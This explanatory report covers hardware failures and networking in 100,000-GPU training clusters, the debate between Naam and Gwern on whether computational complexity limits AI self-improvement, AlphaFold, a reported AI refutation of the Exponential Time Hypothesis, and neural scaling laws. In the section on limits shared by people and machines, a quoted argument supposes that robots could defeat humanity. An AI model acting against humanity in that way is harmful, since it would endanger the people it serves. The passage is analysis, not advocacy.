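A search engine can return slightly worse results when a server is missing, but the usual way of training an AI model requires every chip to work. The chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), each process part of a batch of data, then combine their adjustments and start the next batch together. Each round of communication is only as fast as its slowest transfer, according to *MRC & MSCCL++*, a set of MVAPICH User Group slides on network design. This is the tail-latency problem again. If a chip or a connection fails, the whole job stops and restarts from its last saved copy, called a checkpoint.

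If one component fails every M hours on average, a system with N of them has a failure every M/N hours on average. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each network link lasts five years on average. Five years is about 44,000 hours, so some link would fail about every 26 minutes.

The best-known measurements of failures in a large training run come from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the run used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on productive training because it had automated most of the recovery. The same paper reports 97% for a three-month ByteDance run on 9,600 GPUs. Both runs lost far less time than the training of OPT-175B, an earlier and smaller Meta model, in which failures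 took up 56% of the time, according to a survey cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026).

If failures increase in proportion to the number of chips, Llama 3's failure rate implies an interruption every 30 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites the same estimate and reports that failures rose with size on two Meta research clusters with about 24,000 GPUs in total.

A simple calculation gives the share of time that an unchanged design loses at such a failure rate. Suppose that saving a checkpoint takes c minutes, the system saves one every t minutes, and failures come every F minutes. Saving takes up c/t of the time, and each failure destroys t/2 minutes of work on average, or t/(2F) of the time. The sum of these two shares is smallest when t = √(2cF), where it equals √(2c/F). If saving takes half a minute and restarting takes ten, a failure every three hours wastes about 13%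 of the time, including restarts, with a checkpoint every 13 minutes. A failure every half hour wastes about 52%, with a checkpoint every five and a half minutes.

Meta's experience at that size was similar. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by researchers at Meta and three other organisations, puts productive time at 44% for the usual design on about 100,000 GPUs, with a ten-minute stall after each failure. A ten-minute stall every half hour would waste only a third of the time, not 56%, so either failures were more frequent than that or each one took up more time than the stall.

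To shorten the stall, they divided the cluster into groups that each train a full copy of the model and combine their results after every batch. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and the group rejoins the others once it has caught up. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised productive time to 80%. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) puts the size of a group at about 4,000 GPUs, so one failed chip still idles thousands of working ones. Storing a full model in every group also takes more memory than spreading one copy over the entire cluster.

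By these figures, going from 16,384 GPUs to about 100,000 (6.1 times as many) would have given Meta at most 3 times as much productive chip time with the old design. The new design gave up to 5.4 times as much. These figures count only the time spent training, not how much work the chips do in that time, which can fall when they wait for data from elsewhere in the cluster.

### Communication across 100,000 chips

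Such waiting becomes harder to avoid as a cluster spreads out. Meta's cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs occupied several buildings. Si and colleagues report that the delay for a message was 7 times as long between racks in the same zone of a building as within one rack, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. Meta gave the connections between zones more capacity than they had in the Llama 3 network, and placed chips that exchange the most data close together.

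Meta also changed how the chips pass data to each other. In a ring, each chip sends data to the next, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of chips. Meta replaced rings in some operations with a scheme in which the amount of data each chip holds doubles at every step. With 1,024 chips, this takes 10 steps instead of 1,023. Meta kept the ring for combining results between groups because the ring limits how much traffic is in the network at once.

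These changes, and others that made better use of the chips, shortened each training step by up to 12%. Start-up time improved much more. Before training begins, the chips must set up their connections, and *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case where this took 1,000 seconds with only 2,048 GPUs. At 96,000 GPUs, Si and colleagues made start-up up to 11 times faster than with the standard software.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* announced another redesign, a network protocol called MRC that OpenAI had developed with five hardware and cloud companies. MRC sends the pieces of each transfer over hundreds of paths at once and avoids paths that fail, as The Decoder's *OpenAI built a networking protocol with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft, and NVIDIA* explains. It also allows a layout that links more chips with two layers of switches. If each switch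 has k connections, two layers can link about k²/2 chips. A switch that handles 64 connections at 800 gigabits per second can instead handle 512 at 100, which raises the limit from about 2,000 chips to the 131,000 that Converge Digest reports, but every chip then needs links to eight parallel networks.

Faults that don't stop the job are harder to find. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip returns wrong numbers without an error message. Meta blamed it for six interruptions of the Llama 3 run, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Other components keep working but slow down. *MCCL* describes these as a harder problem than outright failures because they can slow the entire cluster for thousands of training steps before anyone traces the cause.

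The evidence for still larger clusters comes from simulation. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose giving each part of the data to several groups of GPUs, so that the others can fill in when one fails. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this cut training time by 40 to 50% compared with ordinary duplication. However, it requires two to three times as much computation as training without duplicates, a major drawback for a company that is already short of compute.

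### Bias towards systems that survived

Google's and Meta's engineers were describing systems that had survived their growth, at companies that could afford to rebuild them. Few conference talks describe search engines that collapsed under their traffic. Dean's history therefore shows that repeated redesigns can keep a system working through a thousandfold increase in queries, but not how often such attempts succeed. His interval of 10 to 100 times also comes from one company's experience, with no count of systems that needed rewriting sooner or later.

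Published measurements have a similar gap. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* reports that researchers other than Gunther have largely ignored what happens once adding machines reduces output. Developers have little reason to publish results from that range. The work of McSherry and colleagues suggests that the bias can be large, since some of the systems they examined had appeared at leading conferences but never outperformed a single core.

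The evidence on training clusters is also biased in the other direction, because engineers who present a remedy benefit from making the original problem look severe. Meta's 44% and 80% figures come from the same paper, and nobody outside the company has repeated the comparison. The failure rates are more trustworthy because they follow from simple arithmetic about large numbers of parts, and because the Llama 3 count and the estimate from link lifetimes both imply a failure about every half hour at 100,000 chips.

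## Do hard problems set a limit on AI?

How much a developer gains from a larger cluster depends on how quickly its problems get harder. The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argued in early 2014 that most interesting problems get harder so quickly that no AI could improve itself explosively. His second post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, added some arithmetic. Naam was answering the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who suggested in 1993 that a machine more intelligent than people would design an even more intelligent one in less time, with each round shorter than the last.

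Naam's main example was computational chemistry. An exact model of a molecule requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum physics. Nobody attempts that for systems with more than a few electrons, so chemists use approximations. According to Naam, the running time of even the fastest and least accurate of these grows with the square of the system's size. A dollar bought trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, when the field began, but the field's problems were still hard. He thought designing minds was very likely the same kind of problem.

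### The arithmetic of self-improvement

Suppose a team with a capability of 1 builds an AI with a capability of 2, and the difficulty of building a mind is the square of its capability. The AI can do twice as much design work as the team, but this raises the attainable level by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41. In 2014, Naam applied that factor to the team's level, so he took the AI to be able to design a successor with a capability of 1.41, about 70% of its own.

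This can't be right, because the team, with half the AI's capability, had already built a mind of level 2. Gwern Branwen, the pseudonymous essayist who wrote *Complexity no Bar to AI*, also objected that the AI could easily copy itself to get a mind 100% as capable. Naam later corrected the example so that the AI's successor is about 40% more capable than the AI, and the next one is 19% more capable than that. Each factor is the square root of the one before, and their product approaches 2, so capability levels off at twice that of the first AI.

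The copying objection therefore refutes the 70% figure, but improvement could still gradually stop. Whether it does depends on how steeply difficulty rises and how much computing power and time the AI has. The table below extends Naam's example to other assumptions. In every row, a team at level 1 builds an AI at level 2, and the work an AI can do in one round is its level multiplied by its resources.

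| Difficulty of building a mind of level L | Level of the second AI | Final level with the team's resources | Final level with 1,000 times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 4 | no limit | no limit |
| L^1.5 | 3.2 | 8 | 8 million |
| L² | 2.8 | 4 | 4,000 |
| L³ | 2.5 | 2.8 | 89 |
| 2^L | 3 | 4 | 16 |

Nobody has measured intelligence in such units, so nobody knows which row is realistic. Naam chose the square by analogy with chemistry. In a friendly rebuttal, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

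One theoretical argument weakly supports the steeper rows. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, discusses AIXI, an idealised agent with the highest possible average score over all computable tasks. No computer can run AIXI. Brute-force approximations to it need compute that grows very rapidly with each equal step in intelligence, but developers don't build AI systems that way.

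Gwern also objects that Naam holds resources fixed. Naam's second post lets the AI design better hardware for itself but leaves out hardware from elsewhere. Under the square law, the final level rises in proportion to resources, so if resources doubled every round, each AI could be twice as capable as the last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on AI hardware about 2.5-fold, a combined 3.75-fold. At that rate, the final level would rise 3.75-fold a year in the square-law row but by only about two levels a year in the exponential row.

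If difficulty rises faster than linearly, Naam is right that an AI with fixed resources runs out of improvements, and that further growth has to wait for chip factories, power stations and investors. But his arithmetic doesn't put the stopping point anywhere near human level. Gwern calls the demand for "escape velocity" a straw man, since an AI that stopped improving far above human ability would still change the world. Gwern's point about consequences is fair, but Naam was attacking a claim that Vinge did make, that rounds of improvement would get ever shorter.

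Naam also pointed to a real feedback loop at Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores designed better processors, which then helped design the next ones. Yet the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. Feedback therefore doesn't have to produce acceleration, although a constant doubling time is still exponential growth, and Intel could not copy its best engineers. Naam added that the first AI more intelligent than a person would be far less capable than all the people and machines that had contributed to it, so he considered it generous to assume a starting point of an AI twice as capable as its makers.

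### Exact answers and useful ones

Neither post explains how a steep running time becomes a limit on what AI can do in the world. *Complexity no Bar to AI* fills in the missing premises:

- Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are computationally hard, among them planning, proving theorems and training neural networks.
- Agents can solve hard tasks only at small sizes.
- The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
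- Solving slightly larger problems brings slightly larger rewards.
- Slightly larger rewards have only small consequences in the long run, because they never compound.

If all of these hold, an AI that becomes the best agent changes little. Gwern accepts the logic and rejects every premise.

He disputes the claim that important tasks are hard and therefore solvable only at small sizes, because proofs of hardness usually concern methods that must find the exact best answer to every instance without using chance. Few practical tasks require that, and the records for the travelling salesman problem and SAT support his argument. People can also change the task. For example, a warehouse owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide robots instead of waiting for a robot that sees as well as a person.

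This reply doesn't hold for every problem. The same records show that Concorde failed to solve many circuit layouts, and some versions of the travelling salesman problem are hard even to approximate. Approximate answers can also be wrong without anyone noticing, which Naam considered an important caveat for an AI designing its successor. The caveat matters less where testing takes few resources. An AI can train a small version of a new design and measure its performance, but the small version may not behave like the full-sized one.

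### Protein folding as a test

Naam's list of hard problems included protein folding, so the years since 2014 have tested his argument directly. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In principle, one could work out the shape by calculating the forces between all the atoms. Theorists have proved that even in a much simplified model, where the chain lies on a grid, finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard.

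In 2020 DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in a blind test of predicting protein shapes. The organisers supplied the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. For a typical protein, AlphaFold 2 placed the backbone to within about one ångström, which is less than the width of a carbon atom and close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

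AlphaFold did this by learning from the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had published over about half a century, and by comparing each sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold did not solve the Schrödinger equation or search through all possible folds.

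DeepMind therefore solved the problem of predicting the approximate shapes of typical natural proteins from data. Natural proteins are an easier special case, because evolution tends to keep chains that fold quickly and reliably, whereas the NP-hardness proof covers every possible chain. AlphaFold 2 was less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. It usually gave a single shape for proteins that switch between several, and it could not give a fixed shape to stretches of chain that have none. It also did not show the path a protein takes as it folds, or reliably predict how a single mutation would change the shape.

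AlphaFold is strong evidence that useful answers can be within reach even when an exact calculation would take too much computation. Naam had inferred the opposite for this same problem, and a better method proved him wrong within seven years. AlphaFold is weaker evidence that intelligence alone gets around hard problems, because it depended on decades of laboratory work. There is no archive of comparable quality on how drugs behave inside the body, another of Naam's examples. Genewein and colleagues treat AlphaFold as superhuman in a single domain, which by their definition does not make it a superintelligence.

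### A hardness conjecture under attack

One way around hard problems on Gwern's list is that a widely believed conjecture about hardness may be false, though he ranks this as the least important in practice. In October 2026 AI systems put one such conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in serious doubt. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so P and NP could still differ if it were false.

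OpenAI announced on 26 October that an internal model had refuted the hypothesis, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Anthropic claimed that its own AI had also refuted it. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead a review of OpenAI's proof, but warned that their involvement did not certify the proof.

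Specialists began working out the consequences before the review was finished. In November, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treated the hypothesis as false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still referred to "claims". If the proofs are right, they also give faster methods for many related problems. But the second paper lists problems with no known speedup, mostly ones whose solution has to form a connected network.

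The new methods have made no practical difference so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type would overtake the best existing method on general 3-SAT formulas no earlier than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with some 1,800 digits. A weaker conjecture also remains plausible. Brunner and colleagues show that this conjecture rules out any method whose worst-case time is 2 to the power n^0.9, or 2 to the power of n raised to any other fixed exponent below 1. For a million variables, n^0.9 is about 250,000, so the running times that the weaker conjecture allows are still astronomical.

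The episode does count against one version of the complexity argument. Former Microsoft chief technology officer Nathan Myhrvold had argued that people who work on mathematical problems need never fear for their jobs, because some of those problems will always be hard for computers. Gwern replied that chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and computers had already mastered them. If the new proofs hold, machines have also done original research on computational hardness.

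### The same limits for people and machines

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who argues that if P ≠ NP, the limit applies to all classical digital computers and plausibly to human brains as well, so it gives people no advantage over machines. In his view, robots could defeat humanity with rules of thumb that were merely less imperfect than the ones people evolved, without a fast method for every NP problem. He adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten such an outcome but wouldn't guarantee it.

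Aaronson's point leaves open how large a machine's advantage would be. Gwern argues that it can be large because complexity classes ignore constant factors, and a machine can have better code, specialised chips and far more of them. The gain in problem size depends on the method. With a thousand times more compute, a method that takes n² steps can solve problems about 32 times larger, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle only about ten more items. If both agents use the same method, the premise that the best agent solves only slightly larger problems is therefore false for the n² method and nearly true for the 2ⁿ one.

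Hard problems often don't set a limit on AI. Genewein and colleagues argue that adding compute to brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess. They are responding to the view that intelligence is mostly search, so more compute produces more intelligence. Progress has come from searching more efficiently. A chess program that can estimate which side is ahead doesn't have to follow every line to the end of the game, and one that can guess which moves are promising can ignore most of the others. An agent with better estimates may solve problems that a rival could not solve with a million times more compute.

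For this reason, Genewein and colleagues include complexity theory among the limits on any superintelligence but draw no forecast from it. Complexity limits are often worst-case bounds, and approximate methods often do well with far less computation. The report also lists limits unrelated to running time. For example, experiments on living organisms can go only as fast as the organisms' biological processes, unless someone can simulate the organisms accurately enough.

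### When small advantages matter

Gwern argues that even if the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems, its rewards could be much larger, mostly because of competition. A runner who is a fraction of a second faster takes the whole prize. A delivery company with a profit margin of a few percent gains a lot if it cuts the last one or two percent of waste from its routes.

In these examples, unlike in many tasks, the reward depends on beating somebody or on a thin margin between two large sums. Where the reward is proportional to the result, a slight improvement is worth only slightly more. An improved weather forecast, for example, is still useful even if someone else has a marginally better one.

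Gwern also compares human and cat brains. A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. Each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, yet humans control the planet. The comparison shows that enormous effects are possible despite diminishing returns, but it doesn't isolate the effect of brain size, because people also have language, hands and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

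He uses chess ratings to rebut the claim that small gains never compound. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2,882, and the program Komodo was rated 3,358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If Komodo has a 94% chance of winning each game, independent of the others, it wins a best-of-five match 99.8% of the time.

However, compounding also has limits, as Naam's example shows. Its gains of 41%, 19%, 9% and so on multiply together, but they shrink so fast that the total never exceeds a doubling. A steady gain of 5% per round would overtake that total after 15 rounds. Long-run growth therefore depends on whether each gain makes the next one easier to find, or at least no harder. A chess match doesn't test this, because Komodo doesn't need to improve between games.

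Even if no single AI had much of an advantage, there could be very many of them. Gwern notes that training a human Go champion takes more than 15 years, while copying the program AlphaZero takes only another computer. Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy can include everything the original has learned. Extra copies don't make any single copy more intelligent, but together they might form organisations far more capable than human ones.

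How much the copies add depends on the work. A million copies can serve nearly a million times as many customers as one copy, but if they divide a search through 2ⁿ possibilities, they can handle only 20 more variables. Most research falls between these cases, because researchers have to coordinate and identical copies may all make the same mistake. Naam thought that digital minds with human-level reasoning would be "a big deal" even without runaway improvement. He and Gwern disagree mainly about how quickly improvements would lead to further improvements.

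### What complexity does rule out

Some limits hold for every agent, however intelligent. No program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Theorists have proved that no polynomial-time method plays chess perfectly on boards of every size. If P ≠ NP, which is unproven, then no agent can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

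Such results limit what an agent can do with a problem as stated, but the agent may not need to solve that problem. Suppose an attacker has to guess a secret key by trying every possibility. A computer a million times faster lets the attacker search keys only about 20 binary digits longer, so the defender can cancel the advantage by adding that many digits to the key. But *Complexity no Bar to AI* recounts that, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, American intelligence officers intercepted computers in the post and tapped the private cables between data centres, so they could read messages without breaking the code.

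In other cases, little improvement is possible by any method. A perfect player can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play by both sides always ends in a draw. The best known tour of the world's towns and villages is 7.5 million kilometres long, and even a perfect route planner could shorten it by no more than about 3,500 kilometres.

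## Training experiments: smooth error curves and uneven abilities

Complexity theory does not determine how much an AI model improves when its developers spend more on training. Researchers can measure this directly by training models of many sizes and comparing their errors. They then fit a neural scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its training compute, training data or number of parameters.

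### How researchers measure a scaling law

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that store the vocabulary, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The text came from web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted, and the team set aside 660 million tokens for testing.

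At each position in the test text, a model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. It is 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%. The average loss over the whole test text measures how badly the model predicts.

Kaplan and colleagues plotted this average against compute, parameters and data. On logarithmic axes each plot was close to a straight line, as long as the other quantities were large enough not to hold the model back. For compute, the formula was

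loss = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C is the training compute, divided in the best way between model size and data, and C₀ is a constant. With this exponent, ten times the compute removes only 11% of the loss. The table compares it with the exponents for parameters and data.

| What grows | Exponent | Loss removed by a tenfold increase | Increase that halves the loss | Orders of magnitude measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
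| Training compute | 0.050 | 11% | 1 million times | 8 |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | 9,100 times | 6 |
| Data | 0.095 | 20% | 1,500 times | more than 2 |

The shape of the network mattered little. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth 40-fold, the loss changed by only a few percent.

No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "My name is", even a perfect model can only guess. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their curves would have to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of it and fitted no lower limit. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which corrected their advice on how to divide compute between model size and data, added an error floor, E:

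loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the measured losses. For C4, a collection of web text, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found a floor of 1.87, with A = 521, B = 1,488 and both exponents equal to 0.353.

If the loss has a floor, the 11% figure no longer applies to the reducible loss, the part that training can remove. In the C4 formula, if developers increase model size and data by the same factor, ten times the compute removes a third of the reducible loss, and about 50 times the compute halves it. But the reducible loss is only a small share of the total, so the total improves more and more slowly. The table below starts from a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. The last column applies the exponent of 0.05 to the same starting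 point without a floor.

| Compute | Reducible loss (C4) | Total loss (C4) | Total loss without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 2.18 | 2.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 2.01 | 1.62 |
| 1 million | 0.06 | 1.93 | 1.29 |

The comparison is only illustrative, because the two formulas come from different texts. It does show that a straight line can't continue indefinitely, since at 10,000 times the compute, the formula without a floor gives a loss below the estimated minimum.

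A formula that fits data across eight orders of magnitude can still predict the next one badly. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither of the two original studies checked its predictions on larger runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), which proposes a rival formula, tested the original formula that has a floor and found that it predicted larger runs poorly. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless finds that the broad relationship has held over six orders of magnitude of model size, up to systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Developers could therefore count on larger models having lower losses, even where they could not predict the exact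 figure.

### Dependable but poor returns

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". With an exponent of 0.05, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of the accuracy, if accuracy is the reciprocal of the loss. The polynomial methods that computer scientists use in practice rarely have a power above 3. OpenAI spent about 70 times as much compute on GPT-3 as on GPT-2, and about 70 times as much again on GPT-4. Ord argues that in most fields, people would take such a need for ever larger inputs as proof that an approach was failing.

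The 20th power depends on Ord's choice of measure. Because the loss is a logarithm, halving it from 6 to 3 raises the typical probability of the right token from 0.25% to 5%, a factor of 20. Small reductions also add up over a long text, so lowering the average loss by 0.1 raises the probability that a model assigns to a typical 100-token passage by a factor of about 22,000. A million times the compute is still a very large increase, but it improves predictions more than the word "halving" suggests.

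Ord accepts that small reductions in loss can make a large difference to users. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by only 19%, yet he describes the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as a perceptible leap. He adds that profits could rise much faster than technical measures. If an AI system could do half of all human work, a company might profit from a training run thousands of times larger than any before it.

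No comparable law connects a model's prediction error to profit, though, and reducing the error may not bring more profit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved in line with the scaling laws.

Doubling compute reduces the loss by about 3% under Kaplan's formula, so steady progress requires multiplying compute repeatedly, unless developers also find better methods.

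### Why the curves are smooth

Nobody has a complete explanation for the power laws, and the partial ones have different implications for where the curves might end. One is based on the geometry of the data. Suppose that texts vary in d independent ways, so each text is a point in a d-dimensional space, and that a network with N parameters in effect divides this space into about N cells and fits a linear rule in each. The width of a cell is then proportional to N^(−1/d). The squared error of a linear rule grows with the fourth power of the width, so it falls as N^(−4/d), a power law whose exponent is small when d is large. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would correspond to about 53 dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) object in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that the exponents in such explanations depend heavily on details of the data, and that their connection to real language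 models is still unclear.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead supposes that a network learns many separate skills and facts, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose that text requires the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1). All the skills after the n-th then account for a share of the text proportional to n^−α, so the reducible loss is a power law in the number of skills learned, even though the network acquires each skill all at once. If α is 0.4, for example, learning ten times as many skills removes 60% of the reducible loss.

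To test the idea, they made a dataset of 500 small puzzles. In each, a network saw 100 binary digits and had to decide whether the sum of three particular digits was odd or even. Some puzzles were far more common than others. On each puzzle, the loss stayed flat and then fell sharply once the network or the dataset was large enough, and rarer puzzles generally needed a larger network or dataset. The average loss over all 500 puzzles fell smoothly, close to the predicted power law.

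Real language models only partly match the theory. Michaud and colleagues examined seven models from the open Pythia family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The average loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model's loss did not fit it. For some individual tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, as the theory predicts. For most tokens, it dropped at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens takes several skills. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

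The theory also predicts that the exponent for data is α/(α + 1), where α is the exponent for parameters. For Kaplan's measurements, this gives 0.071, somewhat below the measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the theory often predicts the exponent for model size correctly but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

In Liu and colleagues' account, a language model represents each token or concept as a direction in a space with at most a few thousand dimensions, but it has to represent more than 50,000 tokens and even more concepts. The directions therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition, and the overlaps cause errors. If many directions are spread evenly through a space with m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling m halves this error.

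Small networks were trained to compress and restore artificial data with 10,240 features. When the networks stored only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did too. When they stored all the features by letting them overlap, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the network's width, for three very different frequency patterns. Four families of open language models showed a similar relation. If developers increase a model's depth in step with its width, the number of parameters, N, grows as m³, so a loss proportional to 1/m falls as N^(−1/3), which is close to the exponent of 0.353 for C4.

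The small networks lacked the layers that a language model uses to process text, so this explanation covers only errors in storage. It also implies that the power law would end once a model had as many dimensions as features, because there would be no overlaps left to remove. In the quantization model, by contrast, the power law lasts as long as there are rarer skills to learn and their frequencies follow the same pattern.

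### Sudden abilities and scoring rules

A smooth average can hide abrupt changes on single tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating the scores of smaller models is therefore not enough to predict such an ability.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. If only a completely correct sum counts, steady improvement on each digit can look like a sudden ability to add, as in the earlier example of a 100-step task. When they rescored the tasks with continuous measures, which give credit for partial progress, most of the jumps became smooth curves. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some real discontinuities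 might exist.

Later experiments found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at many points during training, using two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese. Accuracy began to rise above chance only once the loss fell below a certain value. The probability that the models gave to the correct choice, a continuous measure, had the same turning point. The jumps in Michaud's puzzles also can't be a scoring effect, because they appeared in the loss itself.

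Chance also affects the results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that had learned addition from different random starting values, testing them on longer numbers than they had trained on. Their scores fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. Training only one model at each size could therefore suggest a sharp threshold when larger models are just more likely to land in the successful cluster.

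*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the way abilities are scored explains some reported jumps but not all of them. A smooth measure helps with forecasting only if someone knows to track it before the ability appears. The jump also still matters in practice, because someone who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from nine correct digits out of ten.

### Broken power laws

In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Ethan Caballero and three colleagues proposed a formula for curves that change direction. With one break, it is

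y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

where y is the error or score, x is the amount of compute, data or parameters, and the other letters are fitted constants. When x is far below d, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve has a slope of −c₀ on logarithmic axes, leaving aside the constant a. Far above d, the slope is −(c₀ + c₁). The constant f determines how gradual the change is. Each further break adds three more constants.

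The formula can describe a score that gets worse before it improves, or arithmetic ability that appears late and suddenly. It extrapolated considerably better than simpler formulas on the tasks that Caballero and colleagues collected. It can continue a bend that has started to show in the data, but we can't use it to rule out a bend beyond the largest model trained so far.

### How often task scores follow a trend

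*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) measured how common irregular curves are, using 46 tasks from an earlier study, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions. On 18 tasks, or 39%, the score was close to a straight-line function of a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

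The irregular 61% of tasks includes some on which larger models did improve, but noisily or suddenly. Some of the irregularity came from the set-up. Of the ten tasks that also appeared in another study, three behaved differently there. Scores on Commonsense QA, for example, changed direction in the study that offered fewer answer choices but followed a clean trend in the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the first study found a trend, but the second did not because its models' losses were too similar.

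Even the choice of test text can change the result. On a set of conversational questions, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text. One collection looked better when they measured loss on ordinary web pages, and the other when they measured it on computer code. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews research finding that loss is a more reliable guide to ability when the models have learned from the same data.

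Another approach is to predict the best score developers can reach with a given amount of compute, rather than the score of each model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits a levelling-off curve to the upper edge of the scores of about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. At 10²⁴ operations of initial training, the curve gives an attainable accuracy of 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. These figures depend on the training methods of the time, so they can become out of date even if nobody uses more compute.

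### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful ways of answering more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how this stage scales. In most experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others, with 16 attempts at each. The share of correct answers followed a curve that levels off:

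pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. In one set of comparisons, B was about 2 for the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend. With that value, the model has made 10% of its total gain at a third of M, 90% at three times M and 99% at ten times M. Most of the gain therefore comes within a tenfold increase in compute.

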